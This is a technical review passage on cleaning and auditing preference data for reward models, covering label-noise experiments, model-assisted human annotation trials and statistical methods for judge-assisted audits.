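To test whether cleaning improved training, Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on several versions of HH-RLHF. They exempted up to 1.5% of the pairs from deletion because the prompts in those pairs had few close neighbours, and a rare subject can look like an error. The table shows how often each trained model gave the chosen response a higher implied score than the rejected one. The repaired test set has corrections for the errors that Gemini found.

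| Change to the training data | Original test labels | Repaired test labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.45% | 69.18% |
| 3,830 suspected errors deleted* | 68.76% | 69.57% |
| All 8,344 unprotected flagged pairs deleted, without Gemini | 68.79% | 69.71% |
| 2,890 labels flipped and 974 pairs deleted | 68.96% | 69.77% |
| The same flips and deletions, earlier run* | 68.55% | 69.48% |

*These two runs used an older version of the training software.

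These results don't establish whether flipping is better than deleting. Flipping has the best score, with a gain of 0.51 points on the original test labels and 0.59 on the repaired ones. But the only run that deleted Gemini's suspected errors used the older software, and the flipping run on that software did worse than deletion. The two flipping runs differ by 0.41 points on the original labels, which is most of the 0.51-point gain.

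Song and colleagues then ran a fairer test of whether cleaning helps. They finished training a partly trained model on either the original data or the data with flipped labels, five times each. Flipping the labels produced an average gain of 0.15 points on the repaired test set, about the size of the random variation between runs. Only the last fifth of training differed, so a smaller gain was to be expected. On the 142 test labels that Gemini had reversed, the gain was larger and more consistent, at 3.6 points, but this amounts to about five pairs.

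The theory predicts a small gain. The cleaned labels make up 2.4% of the dataset. If Gemini was right about all of them, and the overall error rate fell from 15% to 12.6%, the formula n(1 − 2ε)² implies an improvement equivalent to about 14% more data. Removing all the flagged pairs without using Gemini did almost as well, even though Gemini classified more than half of them as consistent with similar pairs. A developer with limited money could therefore skip the AI judge, but would lose those pairs.

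### How much random error a reward model tolerates

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) damaged the labels in HelpSteer2 to measure how well a reward model tolerates label errors. These labels have seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and the reward model learns the cut-offs between them. For example, a gap above 2 between two responses' scores might count as "significantly better", and a gap between 1 and 2 as "better".

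In one experiment, researchers replaced some of the labels with random ones. A reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B did as well on benchmarks with 25% of the labels replaced as one trained on the original data, and it still learned something useful with 50% replaced.

Replacing a label does less damage than flipping it, because a new label drawn at random from all seven levels favours the wrong response only three times in seven. If labels are replaced this way, replacing 25% of them reverses about 11% of the preferences, and replacing 50% reverses about 21%. By the formula above, data with 11% of its preferences flipped is worth about 62% as many clean labels. If the dataset is large enough, a loss of that size may not show up in benchmark averages.

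In the other experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels by one level, which they call systematic noise. Even when they moved every label, the average RewardBench score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original data. The reward model could compensate by moving its cut-offs. If an annotator writes "better" whenever others would write "slightly better", the order of the responses remains clear.

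Unlike random errors, errors tied to a pair's content can't be corrected by any cut-off. If the same 11% of reversed labels all fell on the 15% of pairs with a long wrong answer, most labels on those pairs would be wrong, and the reward model would learn those errors. Tolerance of random replacement is therefore almost no evidence of tolerance of systematic error. It does suggest that removing only random errors will bring little benefit, at least when there is plenty of data.

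### Replacing Arena's votes with Gemini's

Driss and colleagues also tested replacing the human labels entirely with a model's. They had Gemini 3 Flash choose the better response in all 155,577 Arena pairs, after removing ties and longer conversations. It matched the human vote 68.1% of the time. The votes are single judgements by visitors, so the remaining 32% includes careless votes and differences of opinion as well as mistakes by Gemini.

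The researchers then trained reward models on 45,000 human votes, on 110,000 labels from Gemini for different pairs, and on both together. They tested how well each model predicted human votes on 547 expert-level prompts. Training on human votes alone gave the lowest loss. Adding Gemini's labels raised the loss, and training on Gemini's labels alone gave the highest.

The agreement rate helps explain this. If Gemini's disagreements were random reversals of human votes, 110,000 of its labels would be about as informative as 14,000 human votes, far fewer than the 45,000 that people supplied. That would explain why Gemini's labels did worse alone, but random reversals shouldn't make a mixture worse than the human votes alone if training accounts for them. Ordinary training doesn't, because it treats both sources as equally reliable, and some of Gemini's differences from people are probably systematic.

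The ranking changed when the researchers gave each pair its own weight, starting at 1. The method trains a small reward model for a while, measures its loss on 3,000 trusted human labels, and calculates how that loss would have changed if each training pair had counted slightly more or less. It raises the weights of pairs that helped, lowers those of pairs that hurt, and continues training with the new weights. After several rounds, the mixture of human and Gemini labels produced the best reward model, and Gemini's labels alone came much closer to the human votes.

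Weighting also lowered the loss on the science, maths and coding pairs from 0.663 to 0.557, and it reduced the influence of 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or manipulators. A simple formula can compute the weights from each pair's embedding, so developers can learn them on a model with 500 million parameters and reuse them for one with 7 billion.

Trusted labels can be more useful for setting weights than for training. When Driss and colleagues split different totals of science, maths and coding labels between the two uses, they got the best result at every total by using 250 to set the weights and training on the rest. They also proved, for a simplified linear model, that extra data can't remove an error that follows an irrelevant feature, but that a few trusted examples can guide the choice of a clean subset. The proof assumes that about half the original labels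 are correct and that the method can find the best subset, which real training can't guarantee.

Weighting has its own risks. In several runs, the reward model kept improving on the trusted labels while getting worse on the test set, so the weights had begun to fit peculiarities of those labels. If the people who made the trusted labels shared a bias, it would also spread to the weights. But here human labels determine which training data is useful, and the 547 test pairs measure the result against other human votes.

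### When a model decides which human labels are wrong

Most cleaning methods use a model to choose which human labels to reject. This can make a dataset less representative of people's preferences while appearing to improve it. Suppose people prefer the shorter response in 60% of a certain kind of pair, while the cleaning model picks the longer one in 80%, and their choices are otherwise unrelated. Out of 1,000 human labels on these pairs, the model's choice matches 120 that favour the shorter response and 320 that favour the longer one. If the developer keeps only those, 73% of the remaining labels favour the longer response, up from 40%.

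A reward model trained on the original labels would choose the shorter response and match 60% of human choices. If trained on the cleaned labels, it would choose the longer one and match 40%. But its score on a benchmark labelled by the cleaning model would rise from 20% to 80%, so a developer who used only that benchmark would conclude that the cleaning had greatly improved the reward model.

Song and colleagues found that models tended to reject the same suspect human labels. Three Qwen and Gemma models disagreed with about 37% of all HH-RLHF test labels, but with 73% to 83% of those that Gemini had called wrong. They disagreed with 87% to 95% of the labels that all three judges had called wrong. The researchers take this as evidence that the test set penalises good models, but they acknowledge that the models may simply share the same preferences. The models also disagreed with 53% to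 61% of the flagged labels that Gemini had accepted.

Evidence from training is also ambiguous. After training on the uncleaned data, which included the pairs that Gemini had called wrong, Qwen preferred the annotator's choice in only 41% of those pairs, compared with 71% of ordinary pairs. Mistaken labels would produce this result, but so would labels that reflect a minority preference, because the model learns mainly from the majority.

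Gemini's instructions were to flag a label only if the chosen response was clearly inferior, which should leave some differences of taste unflagged. But the instructions also ranked harmlessness above helpfulness, so Gemini could flag a label when an annotator had weighed the two differently.

Song and colleagues used Gemini to correct both the training data and the test set, which could have inflated the measured improvement. Their best check against this is the original HH-RLHF test labels, which no model changed. The gain on those labels was nearly as large as on the repaired test set. In the main comparison on the repaired set, 48 of the 50 additional correct answers came from pairs that Gemini had not changed. The small improvement therefore wasn't just a result of using Gemini on both sets. However, the original test labels come from the same annotation project as the training labels,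 so testing on them can't reveal a bias shared by both.

A direct human check would take little work. Three people could each judge the 450 suspicious test pairs and 450 random ones, without knowing which group a pair came from or what Gemini had decided. That would be 2,700 judgements, about as many as Skywork's small team reported making each week.

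## Trials in which people label with a model's help

When an annotator sees a model's suggestion before making the final choice, their contribution depends on how many of the model's mistakes they catch. Researchers can measure this by giving similar groups the same items with and without the model's help. In the trials described here, people tagged interviews, checked facts, looked for flaws in summaries and code, or read figures from tables, but they did not choose the better of two responses. Liu and colleagues' tool ablation did use preference pairs, but it measured the reward models trained on the labels, not the annotators' mistakes.

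### Suggested labels for a subjective task

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) registered their hypotheses before collecting more than 7,000 annotations from 410 crowdworkers. The annotators read quotes from community conversations and chose the labels that applied from a fixed list of themes. The main dataset had 200 quotes from New York about the pandemic and 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" for people who had influenced a health decision. A second dataset had 200 quotes from Boston and 41 labels.

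Five people labelled each quote in each condition. A control group saw no suggestions. One assisted group saw labels from GPT-4 listed under the quote, another saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a third saw the suggested labels already highlighted on the form. Schroeder and colleagues also tested the plain list with labels from Llama 3.1 70B, and repeated the GPT-4 version on the Boston quotes.

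Annotators took longer with the suggestions. They spent an average of 54 seconds on a New York quote without help, 66 seconds with highlighted labels, 78 or 79 seconds with GPT-4's list and 91 seconds with Llama's. On the Boston quotes, the average rose from 72 to 84 seconds. But the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may account for the extra time.

On the New York quotes, people with suggestions gave themselves higher ratings for understanding the task, confidence in their answers, understanding the community and being able to explain its concerns, with small to medium effects. Suggestions did not significantly change how often people failed comprehension checks, which was 11.6% across all conditions. The checks used labels that almost everyone had agreed on earlier, so they could catch inattention but not over-reliance on suggestions for difficult quotes.

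The labels changed a great deal. The table shows the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the annotators also applied to the New York quotes.

| Annotators who applied the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

A majority vote magnifies this kind of influence. If each of five people independently has a 40% chance of applying a label, at least three will apply it 32% of the time. If a suggestion raises each person's chance to 70%, at least three will apply it 84% of the time. A moderate effect on individuals can therefore change most of the final labels. Agreement also stops being good evidence that a label is right, because all five people have seen the same suggestion.

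The shift was large enough to change a researcher's conclusions. Without suggestions, the majority found only four quotes in which people said they had based their vaccine decision on data, making this the rarest personal motivation. With GPT-4's list, the majority found 19, and this motivation tied for second most common.

Showing people a model's suggestions also made the model look much better. Schroeder and colleagues scored each model by F1, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against unassisted labels, but each averaged 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, even though the models' answers were the same in both comparisons. For one label about health education, GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

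These results don't establish that the assisted labels were worse. With 20 themes to consider, annotators may overlook some that apply, and a suggestion can remind them. The experiment had no expert labels to distinguish useful reminders from over-reliance. Llama's labels matched GPT-4's more closely (0.62) than either model's matched those of unassisted people, which is a warning sign because the two models may share an interpretation of the themes that people don't. If so, a second model would tend to confirm the changes the first one caused.

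### Using people only where the model is unsure

Another way to combine people and a model is to have them label separately and then choose between their answers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) call this hybridisation in *Human-AI Complementarity*. In their version, a model rates every item, and the pipeline keeps the rating if the model's confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise it uses a human rating.

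The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority rating served as the reference. The model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotes, reason about each claim and give a verdict. It checked each sentence 50 times. After discarding badly formatted outputs, the researchers used the most common verdict as the model's rating and the share of outputs that agreed with it as the model's confidence.

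The model labelled 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 80.6% of the sentences (an appendix gives 84.7%). Hybridisation with the threshold at 0.62 reached 89.3%, a small but statistically significant improvement on the model alone. It sent only 280 sentences to people. On those, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, a net gain of about 30 correct labels.

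Hybridisation works when people's accuracy falls less than the model's on the cases where the model's confidence is low. It can't correct mistakes the model makes with high confidence. The published figures imply that the model mislabelled about 236 sentences, of which about 125 were above the confidence threshold, so people never saw more than half of its errors. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on new data, although hybridisation beat the model alone at a range of thresholds.

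### Evidence, verdicts and over-reliance

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the model could help people with the 280 sentences it was unsure about. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of its output, and a tenth worked without help. One of the nine groups, in the debate condition, saw a full argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
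|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45%* |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

*Calculated from the other two figures in the row.

Seeing the model's verdict and reasoning helped raters most when the model was right and harmed their accuracy most when it was wrong. On sentences the model got wrong, unaided raters answered correctly more than half the time, but raters who saw its verdict and reasoning did so less than half the time. They over-relied on the model despite an on-screen warning that its verdict could be incorrect.

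Selected quotes without a verdict were the only form of help that produced a statistically significant improvement in overall accuracy. They helped when the model was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because the quotes were useful even when the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The evidence for this improvement is modest, because the p-value of 0.023 would not remain significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons, and the quotes were not significantly better than most other forms of help.

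In a follow-up, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw the quotes, and took a majority vote. Hybridisation with these ratings reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% using the original unaided ratings. The difference may come partly from practice, because people from earlier experiments could join the follow-up.

Later experiments support that explanation. The same pool of raters had improved at fact-checking, from 75.1% to 82.7% individual accuracy without help on the full set. When Jain and colleagues compared assisted and unassisted ratings from this period, hybridisation reached 90.5% with quotes and 90.3% without them. Showing the full output, including the model's confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A form of help that benefits new annotators may therefore be useless or harmful a few weeks later, and a trial at the start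 of a project won't reveal this.

### Written critiques and false alarms

Trials of model-written critiques began before language models could reliably check facts. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) asked people to list the flaws in summaries of long passages. Some received eight critiques from a model, which they could use, edit or ignore. The people with critiques found about 50% more flaws than those without, and took only a little longer, because they had more to write.

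To test whether a model's help made criticism better as well as more plentiful, the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones.

False alarms increased even though the percentages were similar. The average number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, so at those rates of validity, the number of invalid ones must have risen from about 0.23 to 0.39. With help, labellers found fault with 78% of ordinary model-written summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. If a preference pipeline showed critiques of only one response in a pair, that response could lose because it had received more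 scrutiny.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to code. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, largely on programs into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. Because the researchers knew where these bugs were, they could check whether a critique had found them. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

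In the assisted condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments but seldom added any. The combined critiques were more thorough than those people wrote alone, but no more thorough than the model's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the model's, though more than people's own. The contractors therefore mainly removed false alarms and found few bugs that the model had missed.

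The balance between missed bugs and false alarms is partly a setting that developers choose. CriticGPT's search method produces 28 candidate critiques and keeps the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + c × number of highlighted passages

where c is a constant. A higher c selects longer critiques, which catch more bugs but include more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would produce the best training data. Testing this would have meant collecting a separate set of labels, and training a model on it, for each setting.

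OpenAI also applied CriticGPT to real training data for ChatGPT, which makes this the closest of the critique trials to preference labelling. The researchers selected answers that a contractor had rated "flawless" but in which CriticGPT reported a problem. Contractors who reviewed these answers alongside the critiques agreed in 24% of cases that a problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

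The fourfold difference overstates how much the critiques helped the reviewers. The 24% comes only from answers CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% seems to come from "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the answers and missed no serious problem, 24% of the flagged answers would be 6% of the total, and the critiques would have helped only by choosing what to review. The researchers also had no reference for checking whether the contractors were right to change their minds. The result does show that a critic can direct people to hundreds of answers they will want to rate again.

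Neither project trained a model on the assisted ratings to see if the model improved. McAleese and colleagues assumed that it would, but warned that critics could introduce new, consistent biases while removing human ones.

### Effort, pay and attitudes to AI

A larger trial, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), looked at why people accept wrong suggestions. Its 2,784 participants checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves so they could control which were wrong. Each participant checked ten, and the researchers measured performance on the last seven, four of which contained an error.

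Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong suggestion as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right figure. This small extra step made people reject fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Accuracy hardly changed (68% with the extra step and 66% without it). If a labelling screen let people accept the model's choice with one click but required a written reason to disagree, they would probably accept more of the model's errors.

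People caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught 31% of the errors that they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. One correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a particular rule, and only 21% of people accepted it. Human review therefore worked best on errors that a simple program might also catch.

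Bonuses made little difference. Beck and colleagues offered one to the most accurate 10% of participants, with no clear effect on accuracy. Jain and colleagues offered an extra hour's pay to raters who were right at least 80% of the time. Unaided raters did better on the sentences that the model got wrong, but those who saw its reasoning and verdict still over-relied on it. Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong also had no clear effect on how people judged the next seven.

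People who were sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. This is a correlation, and only 1,230 of the participants had taken the survey. The sceptics' advantage in accuracy also depends on how often the suggestions are wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 25% of correct suggestions, while a more trusting person catches 60% and wrongly rejects 15%. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic is right slightly more often (72% compared with 71%). If only one in ten is wrong, the trusting person is right more often (82.5% compared with 74.5%), so the trial doesn't justify hiring only sceptics to check a good model.

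The trial measures how often people accept wrong suggestions. Because everyone in it saw suggestions, it can't separate errors caused by over-reliance from errors people would have made working alone.

### Choices in the design of the task

Jain and colleagues' results suggest that when the model is often wrong, people should see evidence before a verdict, or without one. The choice is harder with a more accurate model. Suppose the model is right on 900 of 1,000 items, and people respond to its help as they did in the fact-checking trial. If they see the reasoning and verdict, they would make about 126 errors where the model is right and 55 where it is wrong, or 181 in total. If they see only the evidence, they would make about 186 and 36, or 222 in total. Showing the verdict reduces total errors, but it increases the errors people share with the model by about half, and those are more likely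 to be systematic.

This calculation is only a rough guide, because the rates come from sentences on which the model was unsure. It still shows why average accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a labelling screen. Beck and colleagues cite 2010 research that found the same trade-off in older annotation tools. People who corrected a program's labels made more systematic errors and fewer random ones than people who labelled from scratch.

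None of these trials tested showing people the suggestion only after they had made their own judgement. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments, outside preference labelling, in which asking people for an initial decision reduced over-reliance. The extra step takes time, and people may still give way to a persuasive argument. But recording both answers lets a developer who has reliable reference labels for some items count how often the suggestion corrected a mistake and how often it caused one.

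Displaying the model's confidence is an unreliable safeguard. In the fact-checking trial, people who saw a verdict with a confidence score over-relied on the verdict, even though the scores were fairly well calibrated and came with an explanation of what they meant. People who saw only the verdict also did worse when it was wrong, but that drop narrowly missed statistical significance, so the trial doesn't establish that the score caused the over-reliance. Confidence was more useful for deciding which sentences needed a person.

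None of the trials varied time pressure, so they provide less evidence about its effects. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which people stayed closer to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. In their own trial, people who spent longer missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. All nine forms of help in the fact-checking trial made people slower. If an employer introduces suggestions and raises the hourly target at the same time, annotators can meet the target only by checking less, and the trials give no estimate of how accurate their labels would be.

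### How far the findings apply to preference pairs

The fact-checking results should carry over best to pairs where one response is right and the other wrong. An annotator who sees "correct" beside a response, as Skywork's annotators did on many objective pairs, is in much the same position as a rater who sees a verdict on a sentence. The danger is lower where the model is nearly always right, but the annotator is then likely to find fewer of its remaining mistakes. Unlike with a single sentence, a contradiction between the two responses can alert the annotator to a problem.

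Findings about critiques are harder to apply to preference labelling. Saunders and colleagues first had people compare answers, but found that task more difficult to work with and switched to having them find flaws. Even with a valid critique of each response, an annotator must still decide which flaw matters more, and finding more flaws doesn't necessarily improve that decision.

The theme-labelling experiment is the closest evidence for subjective preference pairs, but its effects are probably larger than they would be for such pairs. Some of the shift in that experiment could have come from suggestions reminding people of labels they had overlooked. A preference pair has only two options, both on the screen, so a suggestion can't remind people of a missed one, but it can still influence those who have no strong view.

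Suppose people working alone would choose the longer response in half of 200 close pairs, while a model recommends it in 160 of them. If annotators follow the model's recommendation 80% of the time, they will choose the longer response in 136 pairs, or 68%. Because the responses in each pair are about equally good, a reviewer reading the pairs one at a time would find nothing to correct, but a reward model trained on these labels would learn to favour length. Detecting the shift would require a comparison with labels from people who judged similar pairs without seeing the recommendations.

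## How a curated dataset is audited against human judgement

An audit estimates how well the labels across a whole dataset match human judgement. The auditor gives a random sample of response pairs to people who haven't seen any model's recommendation, then counts how often they pick the response that the dataset marks as chosen. The count's reliability depends on how many pairs they judged, which ones, and under what conditions.

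### Which pairs to check, and how

A curation pipeline can wrongly keep a label, flip one or discard a pair, so an auditor needs random samples of the kept, flipped and discarded pairs. Checking only the kept pairs would miss the fault in a filter that reaches high accuracy by discarding every difficult pair or every minority preference. A random sample of the pool before curation also provides a baseline for measuring improvement.

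A purely random sample contains few pairs from small categories. In Skywork's SynPref-40M, role-playing makes up 0.37% of the pairs and Chinese about 2.5%, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about four role-playing pairs and 25 Chinese ones. The auditor can instead divide the dataset into strata by subject, language and difficulty, and draw at least 100 or 200 pairs from each. To get an overall rate, the auditor weights each stratum's result by its share of the dataset, so that role-playing still counts for only 0.37%.

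Annotators should see neither the original label nor the model's output, because seeing either can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. Kept, flipped and discarded pairs should be mixed so that annotators can't guess how the pipeline handled each pair. At least three people should judge each pair and be able to call a tie. If they split, the two responses are probably close in quality, and the pair's label is a less serious problem than one they all reject.

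If developers put audit pairs in a judge's prompt, or adjust a filter until it does well on them, the audit set becomes tuning data and they need a fresh sample to measure the result.

The number of pairs determines the margin of error. For an agreement rate p measured on n random pairs, the 95% margin is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

An agreement rate of 86% on 200 pairs has a margin of error of 4.8 points either way. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 1,150 pairs, whether the dataset has 100,000 labels or 26 million. Comparing filters takes more pairs. If one filter scores 86% and another 84%, each on its own sample of 200, the difference has a margin of 7 points. Even with about 2,450 pairs per filter, the margin would be as large as the 2-point difference.

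This formula accounts only for random variation in which pairs are sampled. If the same three people judge all 1,150 pairs, a preference they share will affect the result even if the margin of error is small.

### Skywork's test of its own filter

Liu and colleagues checked the automatic stage of their pipeline by asking people to judge a random sample of pairs that the filter had kept or flipped. They repeated the test with older Skywork reward models in place of the new ones. The table shows how often people agreed with the label after filtering.

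| Reward models in the filter | Kept pairs | Flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Older model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best reward model from stage 1 | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold reward models together | 86% | 92% |

In describing the test, Liu and colleagues don't give sample sizes or say how many people judged each pair, whether the judges could see the original label or the filter's decision, or whether they used the attributes and tools from the main protocol. They also don't give separate results for different subjects or for pairs that the pipeline would discard without flipping. They call the evaluation rigorous, but say elsewhere that they lacked the resources to check the flipped pool rigorously.

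Some conclusions don't depend on the missing details. The 15-point lead over the older models on kept pairs would exceed its margin of error with about 60 pairs per filter, and the 32-point lead on flipped pairs would do so with about a dozen. If errors are random, n labels with error rate ε count as n(1 − 2ε)² clean labels. A flipped label that is right 60% of the time therefore counts as 0.04 of a clean label, while one that is right 92% of the time counts as 0.71, so the improvement in flipping is large. But the two-point gain on kept pairs from adding the best reward model to the gold one could easily be chance.

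The 92% is high compared with agreement between people, which was about 73% in the InstructGPT and Reddit-summary projects. Annotators who are each right 90% of the time would agree with a perfect set of labels only 90% of the time, so 92% agreement requires unusually reliable annotators or some mistakes that they share with the filter. The flipped pairs may have been easy, since a filter is most likely to reject a label when the mistake is obvious. Agreement would also be higher if the annotators saw the filter's decision or followed the same written guidelines as the people who made the gold labels. Without details of the procedure, readers can't tell which of these explanations apply.

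The results also suggest that the original labels were surprisingly inaccurate. If the samples represent the 26 million kept pairs and the 14 million others, people agreed with the original label on 86% of the first group and 8% of the second, or 59% overall, which is not far above chance. Most estimates for HH-RLHF put the share of correct labels at 75% to 85%. Labels in other public datasets may be worse, especially those made by older models. Or the flipped sample may have come only from pairs that both reward models rejected, and so contained more obvious mistakes than the rest of the discard pool. A sample of the unfiltered pool would help to settle this.

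### The circular second test

In their other test, described in the section on ablations, Liu and colleagues measured how often each labelling method reproduced the gold labels. On objective pairs, the full method matched 93% of the gold labels, and people without LLM tools matched 81%.

That doesn't mean the full method labels better than people do, because the gold labels can contain mistakes from the tools that annotators used. Suppose annotators accepted a model's wrong verdict on 8 of 100 objective pairs. A method that agrees with 93 gold labels, including those 8 mistakes, is right on 85 pairs. People who agree with 81 gold labels but avoid all 8 mistakes are right on 89, so they label more accurately but score lower against the gold labels.

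A fairer comparison would use new pairs instead of pairs from the gold set, which supplied the prompt examples. Specialists would review every disagreement without knowing which method chose which response. They could also check a random sample of the agreements, since both methods may have made the same mistake.

### Using a judge to extend a human audit

Since 1,150 pairs with three judgements each take 3,450 judgements, developers may want a model to do part of the work. A judge can compare its own choice with the label on every pair in the pool, but its approval rate will include its errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to correct for them without any assumption about how the model makes its predictions. People label a small random sample that the judge has also labelled, and the difference between them on that sample corrects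 the judge's rate for the whole pool:

corrected rate = judge's approval rate in the pool + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) in the sample

Each verdict is 1 if the person or judge approves the label and 0 otherwise. Suppose a judge approves 90% of the labels in a very large pool, and people check 400 of the pairs:

| 400 pairs checked by both | Person approves | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
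| Judge approves | 320 | 40 |
| Judge rejects | 8 | 32 |

The judge wrongly approves 10% of the labels and wrongly rejects 2%, so its 90% approval rate is 8 points too high, and the corrected rate is 82%. The margin of error depends on the variance of the differences between the judge's verdicts and the people's, which is 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136. This gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.1136 / 400), or 3.3 points. The people's verdicts alone also give 82%, but with a margin of 3.8 points. Adding the judge therefore narrows the margin as much as about 120 extra human labels would. Without the correction, the judge would have given 90% with almost no apparent margin of error.

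*PPI++* (2023) explains that with a worse judge, this correction can give a wider margin than the human labels alone. If the judge wrongly approved 14% of the labels and wrongly rejected 6%, the corrected rate would still be 82%, but the margin would grow to 4.3 points. Multiplying the judge's verdicts by a constant, λ, in both parts of the formula fixes this. At λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and at λ = 1 the formula is unchanged. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed λ keeps the estimate unbiased even if the judge is biased. The best λ for the worse judge is about 0.24, which reduces the margin from 4.3 points to 3.7. For the better judge it is 0.69, which reduces the margin from 3.3 points to 3.2.

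A judge that was already used to filter a dataset can't make the human audit of it more precise. If the pipeline kept only the labels that the judge approved, and its verdicts are consistent, it will approve all of them again. The corrected rate then equals the human rate, with the same margin of error. An auditor therefore needs a judge that had no part in the filtering and makes different mistakes from the judges that did.

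*Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead uses the human sample to estimate how often the judge approves right labels and how often it approves wrong ones, then builds a statistical test from those two rates. In the example above, the judge approved 320 of the 328 right labels (97.6%) and 40 of the 72 wrong ones (55.6%). An approval rate of 90% in the pool then implies that the share of right labels is (0.900 − 0.556) / (0.976 − 0.556), again 82%. The rates also show that the judge's main weakness is approving more than half the wrong labels.

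These rates may differ from one part of a dataset to another. A judge could catch nearly every wrong label in arithmetic and hardly any in legal advice. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a stratified version of its correction for such cases, though each stratum needs its own human labels. The rates can also change over time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) warns that companies update the models behind their online services, sometimes without announcing it. Rates measured in March may not apply to verdicts collected in June, so the judge should label the sample and the pool at the same time.

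Correcting a judge for a suspected bias is riskier without human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for length when choosing the best few responses from a larger set. On a collection of summaries where people's scores also rose with length, the correction lowered the score for finding the best ones from 0.52 to 0.43. It also slightly worsened results on Nectar, where GPT-4 tends to rank detailed responses higher. The correction helped only where the reference labels didn't reflect the same preference for presentation as the judge's scores.

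### The limit on how many labels a judge can save

With the best λ and a very large pool, the saving depends only on the correlation r between the human and the judge's verdicts:

saving factor = 1 / (1 − r²)

A factor of 2 means that 500 human labels with a judge are as informative as 1,000 without one. In the example, r is 0.54, which gives a factor of 1.4. A factor of 2 would require an r of 0.71.

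Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can save at most half of the human work, whichever unbiased correction the evaluator uses. The proof covers yes-or-no scores, and a slightly weaker version covers continuous ones. The same limit applies to a preference dataset if the dataset's labels take the place of the model's answers, so the judge has to be more accurate than the labels to save more than half.

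The reduction in human checking is often smaller. If the labels and the judge are both right 86% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the judge reduces the number of human-checked pairs by a factor of 1.5, so an audit with a margin of 2 points needs about 760 instead of 1,150. A judge that was right 95% of the time would bring the number down to about 380. Both reductions would be smaller if the labels and the judge shared errors. The bound therefore allows larger reductions when a strong new judge audits labels from a weaker one. Dorner and colleagues saw factors above 2 in their experiments when leading models judged much weaker ones. The bound matters most for a developer whose pipeline already uses the best judges available.

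Dorner and colleagues also explain why a high agreement rate is poor protection against bias. If a judge and a person agree on 90% of verdicts, the other 10% could all be errors in the same direction, making the judge's overall rate 10 points too high or too low. Two datasets would then have to differ by more than 20 points for the judge's rates to be certain to rank them correctly.

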